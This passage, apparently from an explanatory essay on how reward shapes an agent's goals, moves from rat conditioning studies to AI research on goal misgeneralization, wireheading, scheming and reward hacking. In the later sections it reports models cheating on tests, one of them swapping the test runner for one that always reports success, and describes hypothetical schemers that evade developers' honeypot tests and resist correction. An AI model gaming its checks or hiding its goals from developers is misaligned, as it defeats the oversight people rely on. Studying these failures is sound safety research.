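At least in these experiments, however, the rats used their world model to predict food after the sound without coming to want the sound itself. Sharpe and colleagues included a preconditioned cue in their lever experiment, and the rats would not work for it. This also counts against a simpler explanation, in which the light reminds the rat of the sound during the second stage and the remembered sound gets credit for the food. Byrnes's rule would allow that, since the sound would be an active part of the thought. But if the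 sound had gained value this way, the rats should have pressed the lever for it.

The places in a maze are different, because the animal has to pass through them to reach the goal. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. The first group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer wrong turns. The second never found any and improved only a little. The third found food for the first time on the eleventh day, and by the next day it made about as few errors as the first group. Its rats had apparently learned the layout during the first ten days without showing it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

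With one-step temporal-difference learning, value would move back one choice point per rewarded run, so it would take 14 such runs to reach the first. An eligibility trace could carry value there in one run, but it would also credit every wrong turn the rat had made on that run. A map of the maze avoids both problems. The early runs may have included some reward, since the experimenters took the rats out of the maze at the end. This could explain why even the group without food improved a little.

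Latent learning can affect behaviour once a need arises, as well as once a reward is introduced. In a 1978 experiment by Fudim, rats drank almond and banana solutions, one of which also contained salt. When Fudim later made the rats need salt, they drank more of the flavour that had been paired with it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, point out that such studies left open whether the animals found the cue attractive or merely used it to relieve their distress.

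### A new need

To settle this, Robinson and Berridge ran the salt experiment mentioned earlier, with a cue that rats actively disliked. They implanted a thin tube in each of 12 rats' mouths. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, the tube next delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

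After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their responses to the other two levers didn't change. When the rats later tasted the salt in this state, they licked their lips and paws as they normally did for sugar. After they had free access to milder salt water for five days, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the Dead Sea solution again.

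The sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever could be attractive, but then the third lever should have become more attractive too.

#### When animals need to taste first

Other experiments seem to contradict this result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe one in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water is especially good when thirsty. Other rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training strongly preferred the lever. Psychologists use the term *incentive learning* for this process, in which an animal learns from experience how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state.

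Dayan and Berridge describe an older example, which Thistlethwaite published in 1952. Rats that had always been thirsty in a maze kept going to the water instead of the food the first time they were hungry there. They switched to the food once they had eaten it there while hungry.

#### Three explanations

Dayan and Berridge think that the salt lever makes the rat expect *saltiness*, which the brain stores separately from how unpleasant it was. The brain then works out what saltiness is worth in the body's present state. They call this model-based because the rat must know which outcome follows the cue, not just how good or bad past outcomes were. Actions may differ from cues because the brain judges an action's outcome from memories of enjoying it, and those memories must come from the same bodily state. Or the brain may have an estimate of the new value but be too unsure of it, and so rely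 on habit until the rat tastes the outcome. Dayan and Berridge leave open which explanation is right.

They also acknowledge that nobody has worked out a full algorithm for their proposal. The closest attempt, by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, adjusts the learned value of a cue by a factor $\kappa$ that represents the state of the brain and body:

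$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

If the cue's learned value $r_t$ is −2 and nothing of value follows, the total is −2 at $\kappa = 1$ and +2 at $\kappa \approx 55$. The formula reproduces the reversal but doesn't explain how the brain computes it.

Byrnes explains the results of both kinds of experiment by how closely the reward followed the lever. He attributes the reversal to a separate prediction of salt, which innate circuits evaluate according to the body's current needs. Predictions of bodily reactions like this one fade within seconds or when something else intervenes, while predictions of valence reach much further back. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, so the lever could trigger a prediction of salt. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to leave the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap, so only the prediction of valence reached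 back to the lever.

One of Balleine's own results supports this. In a 1992 study, he trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were full. They kept pressing the lever that gave access to food, but rarely opened the flap in front of the food. Their hunger level affected how often they opened the flap without their having to taste the food again, even though opening it was a learned action like pressing the lever. The flap might have smelled of food, but a more systematic study in 1995 again found that actions closer to the food depended less on incentive learning. The result doesn't rule out Dayan and Berridge's account, because going to the flap may have been an automatic approach to a food cue.

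Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, argue that the brain doesn't need a model of what follows what. In their model, it learns a separate value $V_i$ for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, by ordinary temporal-difference learning. It then adds these up according to present needs:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

The weight $m_i$ is the current need for reward $i$. *Neural Networks With Motivation* uses a weight of −1 for salt in normal conditions and +1 during a shortage. With those weights, and levers that each predict 10 units, the values are:

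| | Salt predicted | Sugar predicted | Normal value | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt lever | 10 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Sugar lever | 0 | 10 | +10 | +10 |

The rat needs to know only how much salt to expect in total, not when it will come or what will happen before then. But it must keep a running prediction of salt before it has ever needed any, which Millidge and colleagues assume is innate.

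In recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, some neurons responded more to signals for banana and others to signals for juice. This fits separate predictions for the two rewards, though the sample is tiny. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study that also favours a simple mechanism, in which rats without a neocortex still changed their responses to salt cues when they needed salt.

But the simple model doesn't explain why incentive learning is ever necessary. It carries each $V_i$ back from the reward like any other value, so a thirsty rat should immediately press more for sugar water. Byrnes's account is otherwise similar: it also stores separate predictions and uses the body's state to determine what they are worth. A longer delay between the lever and the salt could distinguish the two. According to Byrnes, the reversal should weaken much faster with delay than a rat's ordinary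 attraction to the sugar lever, whereas in the simple model both should weaken at the same rate.

### Features that merely accompanied the reward

The rats in the salt experiment were right about what the lever predicted, but an agent can also be wrong about what earned it a reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. During training, a coin worth a reward of 10 was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

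In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training. To distinguish this from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two hypotheses explained an agent's path: that it was heading for some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, the probability of having a goal was 0.9999 for an agent that went efficiently to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new position.

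The mistake may arise through blocking. If the network learns to recognize the end of the level before the coin, the end of the level gets most of the credit, and little prediction error remains from which to learn the coin's value. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to detect than the true goal or that occur more often.

It was also unclear exactly what goal the CoinRun agent had learned. Its critic gave high values to the end of the level, peaking just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall and past the point the critic valued most, in all 114 attempts that got that far.

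Seeing the coin in other places during training largely prevented the problem. Randomizing its position in 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that it was enough to scatter the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. But a low reward during the test doesn't correct an agent that has stopped learning. DeepMind (2022) described an agent that had learned to follow a guide through a series of coloured spheres. When the guide visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and received repeated penalties.

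#### How many exceptions are enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in one corner of a maze. The mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training mazes. In a version where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1 per cent of the mazes was enough to prevent a similar error.

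Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they hardly change the average return. If a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese loses 1 point in 1 per cent of mazes, its average is only 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best result can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. The mouse has no regret in ordinary mazes but a regret of 1 in the exceptions, so it trains on more of the exceptions.

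The strongest version of this method worked in all three games, even when exceptions made up only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes. But it required knowing the best possible return in each maze. A version that estimated this from the agent's own best attempts did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely did well enough in the unusual mazes to show that a higher return was possible. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptional cases, where designers may make the most mistakes.

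#### Always option A

Language models can learn from a coincidence in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) turned grade-school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. Every reward went to a right answer, but the right answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

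They then tested the models on questions with the answers in random positions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, which is about chance. It scored 67 per cent after training with shuffled answers. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family scored 31 per cent instead of 82. Some larger models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone didn't predict which models would.

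Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. A second model, acting as judge, found this in 66 per cent of cases for a 3-billion-parameter model, but a simpler check for the right number in the reasoning found it in only 19 per cent. The preference for A also spread to other subjects, and on 50 general-knowledge questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after unbiased training. Further training with shuffled answers only partly undid the preference, and two runs of that model still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on those questions.

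It would be a stretch to say that these models *wanted* option A. Offered a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. The content of the options therefore hardly mattered, but a reflex would explain this as well as a goal would. The CoinRun agent is a better example of a goal because it overcame varied obstacles to reach the same end.

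### Predicting goals from a reward history

A complete record of an agent's rewards isn't enough to predict what it will pursue, and the missing information depends on how the attraction arose:

| Why the thing is attractive | What else one needs to know |
|---|---|
| It predicts a reward or helps to get one | How far it is from the reward, how much practice the agent has had, and whether the agent is still learning |
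| A world model links it to a reward | What the agent learned about its surroundings before the reward arrived |
| The body has a new need | Which needs are built in, and which outcomes the agent can predict |
| It accompanied the reward | How often the two came apart in training, and which features the agent learns most easily |

If two rats have identical histories of disgust at salt but one is short of it, that rat will seek salt while the other avoids it. Predicting this difference would require knowing the innate rule. For an agent that learned from a coincidence, the most useful evidence for predicting what it will do is the rare attempts in which the coincidence failed.

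Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with another object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

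The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to set the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so which feature dominates seems to depend on the images and network used.

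Early goals also persisted. Features from the first round kept their value after the second, and a feature that appeared in both rounds gained value at the expense of the new one. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a similar pattern. Suppose an agent first learns that a red cross is worth 10, with the credit split equally between colour and shape, and then that a red diamond is worth 10:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
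|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After training on the red diamond | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The diamond gets only 2.5 because red already predicts half the reward. This agent would prefer a black cross to a black diamond, although its latest training was on diamonds. With the two rounds in the opposite order, it would prefer the diamond. Brown and Young's own, related method represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training they had not used to develop it. But these were small networks choosing among a handful of colours and shapes, and nobody has shown that the method works for a language model, whose possible goals are much harder to list.

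When two goals have always coincided, the rewards alone are not enough to predict which one an agent will pursue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that training that fits several goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other situations. Suppose people mark an agent's answers and never make a mistake during training. An agent that aims to give the correct answer then receives exactly the same rewards as one that aims to give the answer people will mark as correct. Their behaviour differs only once the people make a mistake.

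## Will a trained agent come to want the reward itself?

An agent might learn to want the reward signal instead of the task it was rewarded for, because nothing coincides with reward more reliably than the signal itself. It might then try to take control of the signal. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. In 1958, James Olds reported that rats would press the lever for 24 hours without eating or resting, until they collapsed.

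### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that most trained agents won't end up like those rats. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself.

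His main example is an AI that collects trash. A person presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens the computations behind that behaviour, such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". Later, the AI works out that the button causes these changes, and considers pressing it. Doing so would make the AI more likely to press the button again, but it has no reason to want that, because its training has strengthened its responses to trash, not to thoughts about the button.

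In REINFORCE, the reward only scales the change to each parameter, and the policy need not receive it as an input. A network can therefore learn from millions of rewards without representing any of them.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet it didn't make this their overriding aim. Turner adds that an agent that already cares about collecting trash has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could turn it into an agent that no longer collects trash.

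Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks they don't apply here, because they assume far more exploration than is realistic. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner has since weakened parts of the essay. He originally wrote that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because there would be no such thoughts to strengthen. The revised version says only that acting on thoughts about reward seems the most direct route to becoming one. He also withdrew the general claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. With a baseline, for example, a lower reward than usual weakens them. In 2023, he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

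### The replies

Some critics said the field already knew this. They said *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on how training can produce a model with goals of its own, had been explicit that nobody knew how to make an agent pursue a specified reward. Turner answered that few people had absorbed the point, and that he had missed it himself while doing a doctorate on reinforcement learning. The disagreement is partly about words. A training algorithm searches for policies that get a lot of reward, but a policy it finds may be aiming at something else.

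Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a more substantial objection. He argued that a capable agent that does whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, because the best-rewarded action sometimes isn't the one that best completes the task. Training should therefore favour the first agent over time, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. He also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's view, since many things besides reward shape what people want.

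Turner accepts that thoughts about reward can also gain strength once they occur. If someone thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" and then enjoys it, that thought gets some of the credit. He expects capable agents to develop some desire for reward this way, but a weaker one than their other desires.

The argument is least convincing for agents that plan. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, searches through possible moves for those with the highest predicted chance of winning, which is its reward. Even so, a planner need not want to tamper with its reward signal. Suppose the trash collector can either collect three pieces of trash or press the button 1,000 times:

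| How the planner scores a plan | Collect trash | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward signal it expects to receive | 3 | 1,000 |
| By the amount of trash it expects to collect | 3 | 0 |

Abram Demski discussed this difference in 2017 and called planners of the second kind "observation-utility agents". They judge an imagined future by their present standards, so a plan doesn't score higher by changing those standards.

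Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that Turner's conclusion can fail even for the model-free methods Turner had in mind, because they can produce a network that behaves as if it had a model. Suppose a network learns to choose between two levers by REINFORCE, which has no model of them, and only the left lever gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, a simple network keeps choosing left. But a network that has a memory, receives its past rewards as inputs and has trained through many such switches will try the left lever a few more times, then change to the right, even though its connections are no longer changing. It has learned to track where the reward is and go there.

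### Wanting reward requires a concept of reward

Byrnes's account of desire suggests a middle position. An agent can want reward only if its world model contains a concept of reward and that concept has received credit. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, wanting more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, being willing to do anything for it. Nearly all people have the weak drive, since they like to feel good, but few have the strong one.

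He thinks the strong drive is easy to avoid, because credit only has to go to something other than reward once. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, because a capable AI will probably have a concept of its own reward, and some credit is likely to reach that concept.

Knowing that something is rewarding isn't enough to make it attractive. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is sure that it would give him intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent when he imagines it. His assessors, the parts of the brain that predict valence, learn much more from direct experience than from neuroscience papers, which is why people become addicted to cocaine by taking it and not by reading about it.

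However, pressing the reward button once might be enough to make an AI want to press it again. Suppose the AI assigns a valence of 10 to collecting trash and 0 to pressing the button. It presses the button once, and the actual valence is 100. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule described earlier raises the button's valence to 50, five times that of trash. Turner likewise recommends keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee how pressing the button would affect it.

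Byrnes therefore doesn't want an AI's assessors to match its reward perfectly. They start out random, so without some correction from rewards the AI would have no useful goals. But if training continued until they matched the reward in every situation, they would give the highest ratings to situations where the AI had seized the reward signal. He wants the corrections to go far enough to shape the AI's goals but stop before the match is perfect. However, an AI with settled goals may sabotage further corrections to protect those goals.

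Byrnes thinks a wireheading AI could be dangerous, even if it ends up as passive as a person lost in a drug-induced high. If it expected people to shut it down and repair the fault, it would have a reason to take control of its surroundings before it started wireheading.

### Different motives, same score

Training might produce an agent that wants reward, one that wants something that accompanied reward during training, or one that wants something else. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a way to compare these outcomes. It treats a motive as a pattern in the network that gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. Predicting which motives will survive means tracing how the actions each motive leads to would affect that motive's influence.

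The essay's example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a network that estimates how good an answer is. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward model gives up to two points but can be flattered:

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total | What it might do after training |
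|---|---|---|---|---|
| To write the program its developers intended | 9 | 1 | 10 | Write correct programs |
| Reward | 10 | 2 | 12 | Whatever it expects to be rewarded |
| Long-term power, for a goal of its own | 10 | 2 | 12 | Try to gain power |
| To pass tests and please the reward model | 10 | 2 | 12 | Depends on the mixture |

The agent that wants power is a *schemer*. It seeks a high score because developers would otherwise change it or not use it, leaving it without influence. The essay calls a mixture of narrower motives a *kludge*. Since the last three agents behave identically in training, the reward does not favor any of them over the others. GRPO, for instance, would give all of their tokens the same credit.

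The intended motive is at a disadvantage here only because the reward is flawed. Correcting the faulty test and the reward model would remove that disadvantage but wouldn't rule out the other motives.

Other considerations could break the tie, but they point in different directions. Many different long-term goals could make an agent scheme, which makes schemers more likely. Reward-seekers save time by not reasoning about how a high score serves some further goal. Narrow habits are faster still, but less useful in an unfamiliar task, where an agent that works out what would be rewarded has an advantage. Training also doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably never try some of the available cheats, so they stay closer to what they learned before reinforcement learning.

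Developers can try to tell a reward-seeker from a schemer by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then retrain it. A schemer that recognized the test would refuse in order to protect its future influence. Discarding every model that accepts could therefore leave the developers with schemers.

In May 2026, the essay's author clarified that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives. Culture also strongly shapes people's goals, and AIs that share memories and learn while in use might develop new motives in a similar way. The order of events in training matters too. In a toy model from Geodesic, a research group, the solution an agent learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try early on.

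### When would reward-seeking win?

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns part of this reasoning into equations. The essay calls a model a reward-seeker if it habitually thinks about how to get reward, in many different tasks, and acts on those thoughts. Suppose it does this in a proportion $p$ of its attempts, and earns $r$ on average when it does and $l$ when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

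Training makes reward-seeking more common while $r$ is greater than $l$, but it also makes the model better at the task itself, which raises $l$ and narrows the gap. With the logistic policy used earlier for REINFORCE, the average push towards reward-seeking is $\alpha p(1-p)(r-l)$. If $l$ also follows a logistic function, the push towards ordinary skill is $\alpha(1-p)\,l(1-l)$. For $p = 0.001$, $r = 0.8$ and $l = 0.3$, these are $0.0005\alpha$ and $0.21\alpha$. Ordinary skill improves about 420 times as fast, so the advantage of thinking about reward will probably disappear before the habit spreads.

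Training on many tasks can strengthen reward-seeking more than any one ordinary skill. Suppose that thinking about reward transfers perfectly between tasks and ordinary skill doesn't transfer at all. With 1,000 tasks, the pushes towards reward-seeking add up to 0.5α, while the push towards each ordinary skill is still 0.21α. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would take 10,000 tasks to produce the same push. The essay's simulations show a similar pattern: the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail.

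Turner himself had suggested that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than any task-specific habit. But the toy model assumes that attempts fall into two types and that getting better at a task doesn't also make reward-seeking more effective. Nobody has yet measured the model's quantities in a real training run. One commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

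### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Experiments on language models have mostly examined the related question of what else a model learns when it earns rewards by cheating. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the designers intended, for example by making a program stop before the tests can fail it. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

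In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect after reward hacking. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training, and trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be aligned, although none of the coding tasks included instructions to do so. Safety training then improved its behaviour in ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved in other settings.

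Attempts to repeat this elsewhere have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), used four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They set hard programming problems that a model could solve or get around with any of three hacks. Some runs described the hacks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In others, the model had read about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks. The figures below are for the most misaligned runs with hints and for every run with documents in which the model learned to hack:

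| How the model knew about the hacks | Model | Overall misalignment score (%) | Misaligned when given a chance to frame a colleague (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt | Olmo, 7 billion parameters | 4.0 and 4.3 | 18 and 18 |
| Hints in the prompt | Olmo, 32 billion | 6.4 | 27 |
| Hints in the prompt | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4.1 | 4 |
| Documents | Olmo, 7 billion | 12.8 and 10.0 | 65 and 39 |
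| Documents | Olmo, 32 billion | 6.3 and 5.7 | 25 and 15 |

The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent and appeared mostly in one or two tests. Reading the documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before they had received any reward, so cheating doesn't explain all of the misalignment. The effect of cheating is even less clear for the smaller Olmo model, because a version that couldn't cheat during training also became slightly more misaligned.

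Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a greater variety of coding tasks without telling the models about any hacks, and both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The models also cheated more than before training in unfamiliar settings, including a chess match against a strong program. But they scored close to zero on the tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training.

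This experiment is also evidence about whether the models wanted reward. Yudelson and Ivanov reasoned that a general drive for reward should increase cheating fairly evenly wherever cheating earns reward. But the models cheated much more in tasks that resembled their training or where it was obvious how to score. In a maze task, a model could search the files for the code that calculated its reward. It exploited the code the few times it found it, but it usually didn't look very hard. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. That resembles a kludge more than a reward-seeker, though longer or better-tuned training might have produced something else.

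The tests could also have missed some misbehaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent when the instructions asked for the answer as Python code. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report asked whether they had tried prompts like those used in training. Another said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

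### Changing what a rewarded act teaches

If a reward strengthens whatever led to an action, the effect of rewarding that action should depend on why the model did it. *Inoculation prompting* uses this by asking for the bad behaviour during training, so that a model that cheats is following instructions. Developers then leave the request out when they use the model. In Anthropic's study, the model still learned to cheat, but telling it during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced its other misbehaviour.

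*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with supervised learning. One model learned only from programs that cheated by returning the answer to a single visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it later wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The method also reduced flattery of users, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. But small changes in wording could matter. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

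One explanation resembles blocking. Suppose a model cheats 5 per cent of the time without the instruction and 90 per cent of the time with it. For the logistic policy used earlier, the push from an example of cheating is proportional to $1-p$, which falls from 0.95 without the instruction to 0.1 with it. Because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, the model has little left to learn. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits the explanation less well, because inoculation worked even though no prompt made the untrained model cheat.

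Another possibility is that the model learns the behaviour but associates it with the prompt. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and that "You write insecure code" did so to some extent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt during training. Using a fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions worked much worse in the tests by Wichers and colleagues.

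The clearest evidence that the behaviour survives comes from Dubiński and colleagues. They trained GPT-4.1 on specially formatted questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Asked its name in the same format, the model said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. When the training prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character in role-play, the rate without the prompt usually fell to 1 per cent or less. But restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and the model often answered "Hitler" even when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method that labels bad behaviour with an invented word, where negating the prompt often still produced misaligned answers.

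Models may be less prone to this when they learn from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When a different model had written the false answers, repeating the inoculation prompt made about 22 per cent of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was about 12 per cent, and prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. The same change also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

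Results from reinforcement learning itself are less encouraging than Anthropic's. On the smaller Olmo model, Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, which ranged from forbidding hacks to requesting them. The model learned to cheat under all six, and the effect on wider misbehaviour was unclear. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 finding by Wong and colleagues that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking.

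Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, adding a warning partway through training that cheating was unsafe and a sign of a broken model. The models cheated less for a short time and then resumed, but their scores for wider misbehaviour barely changed. If cheating on request teaches obedience, cheating despite a warning should have made those scores worse. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts the researchers read, so they may have learned to ignore it.
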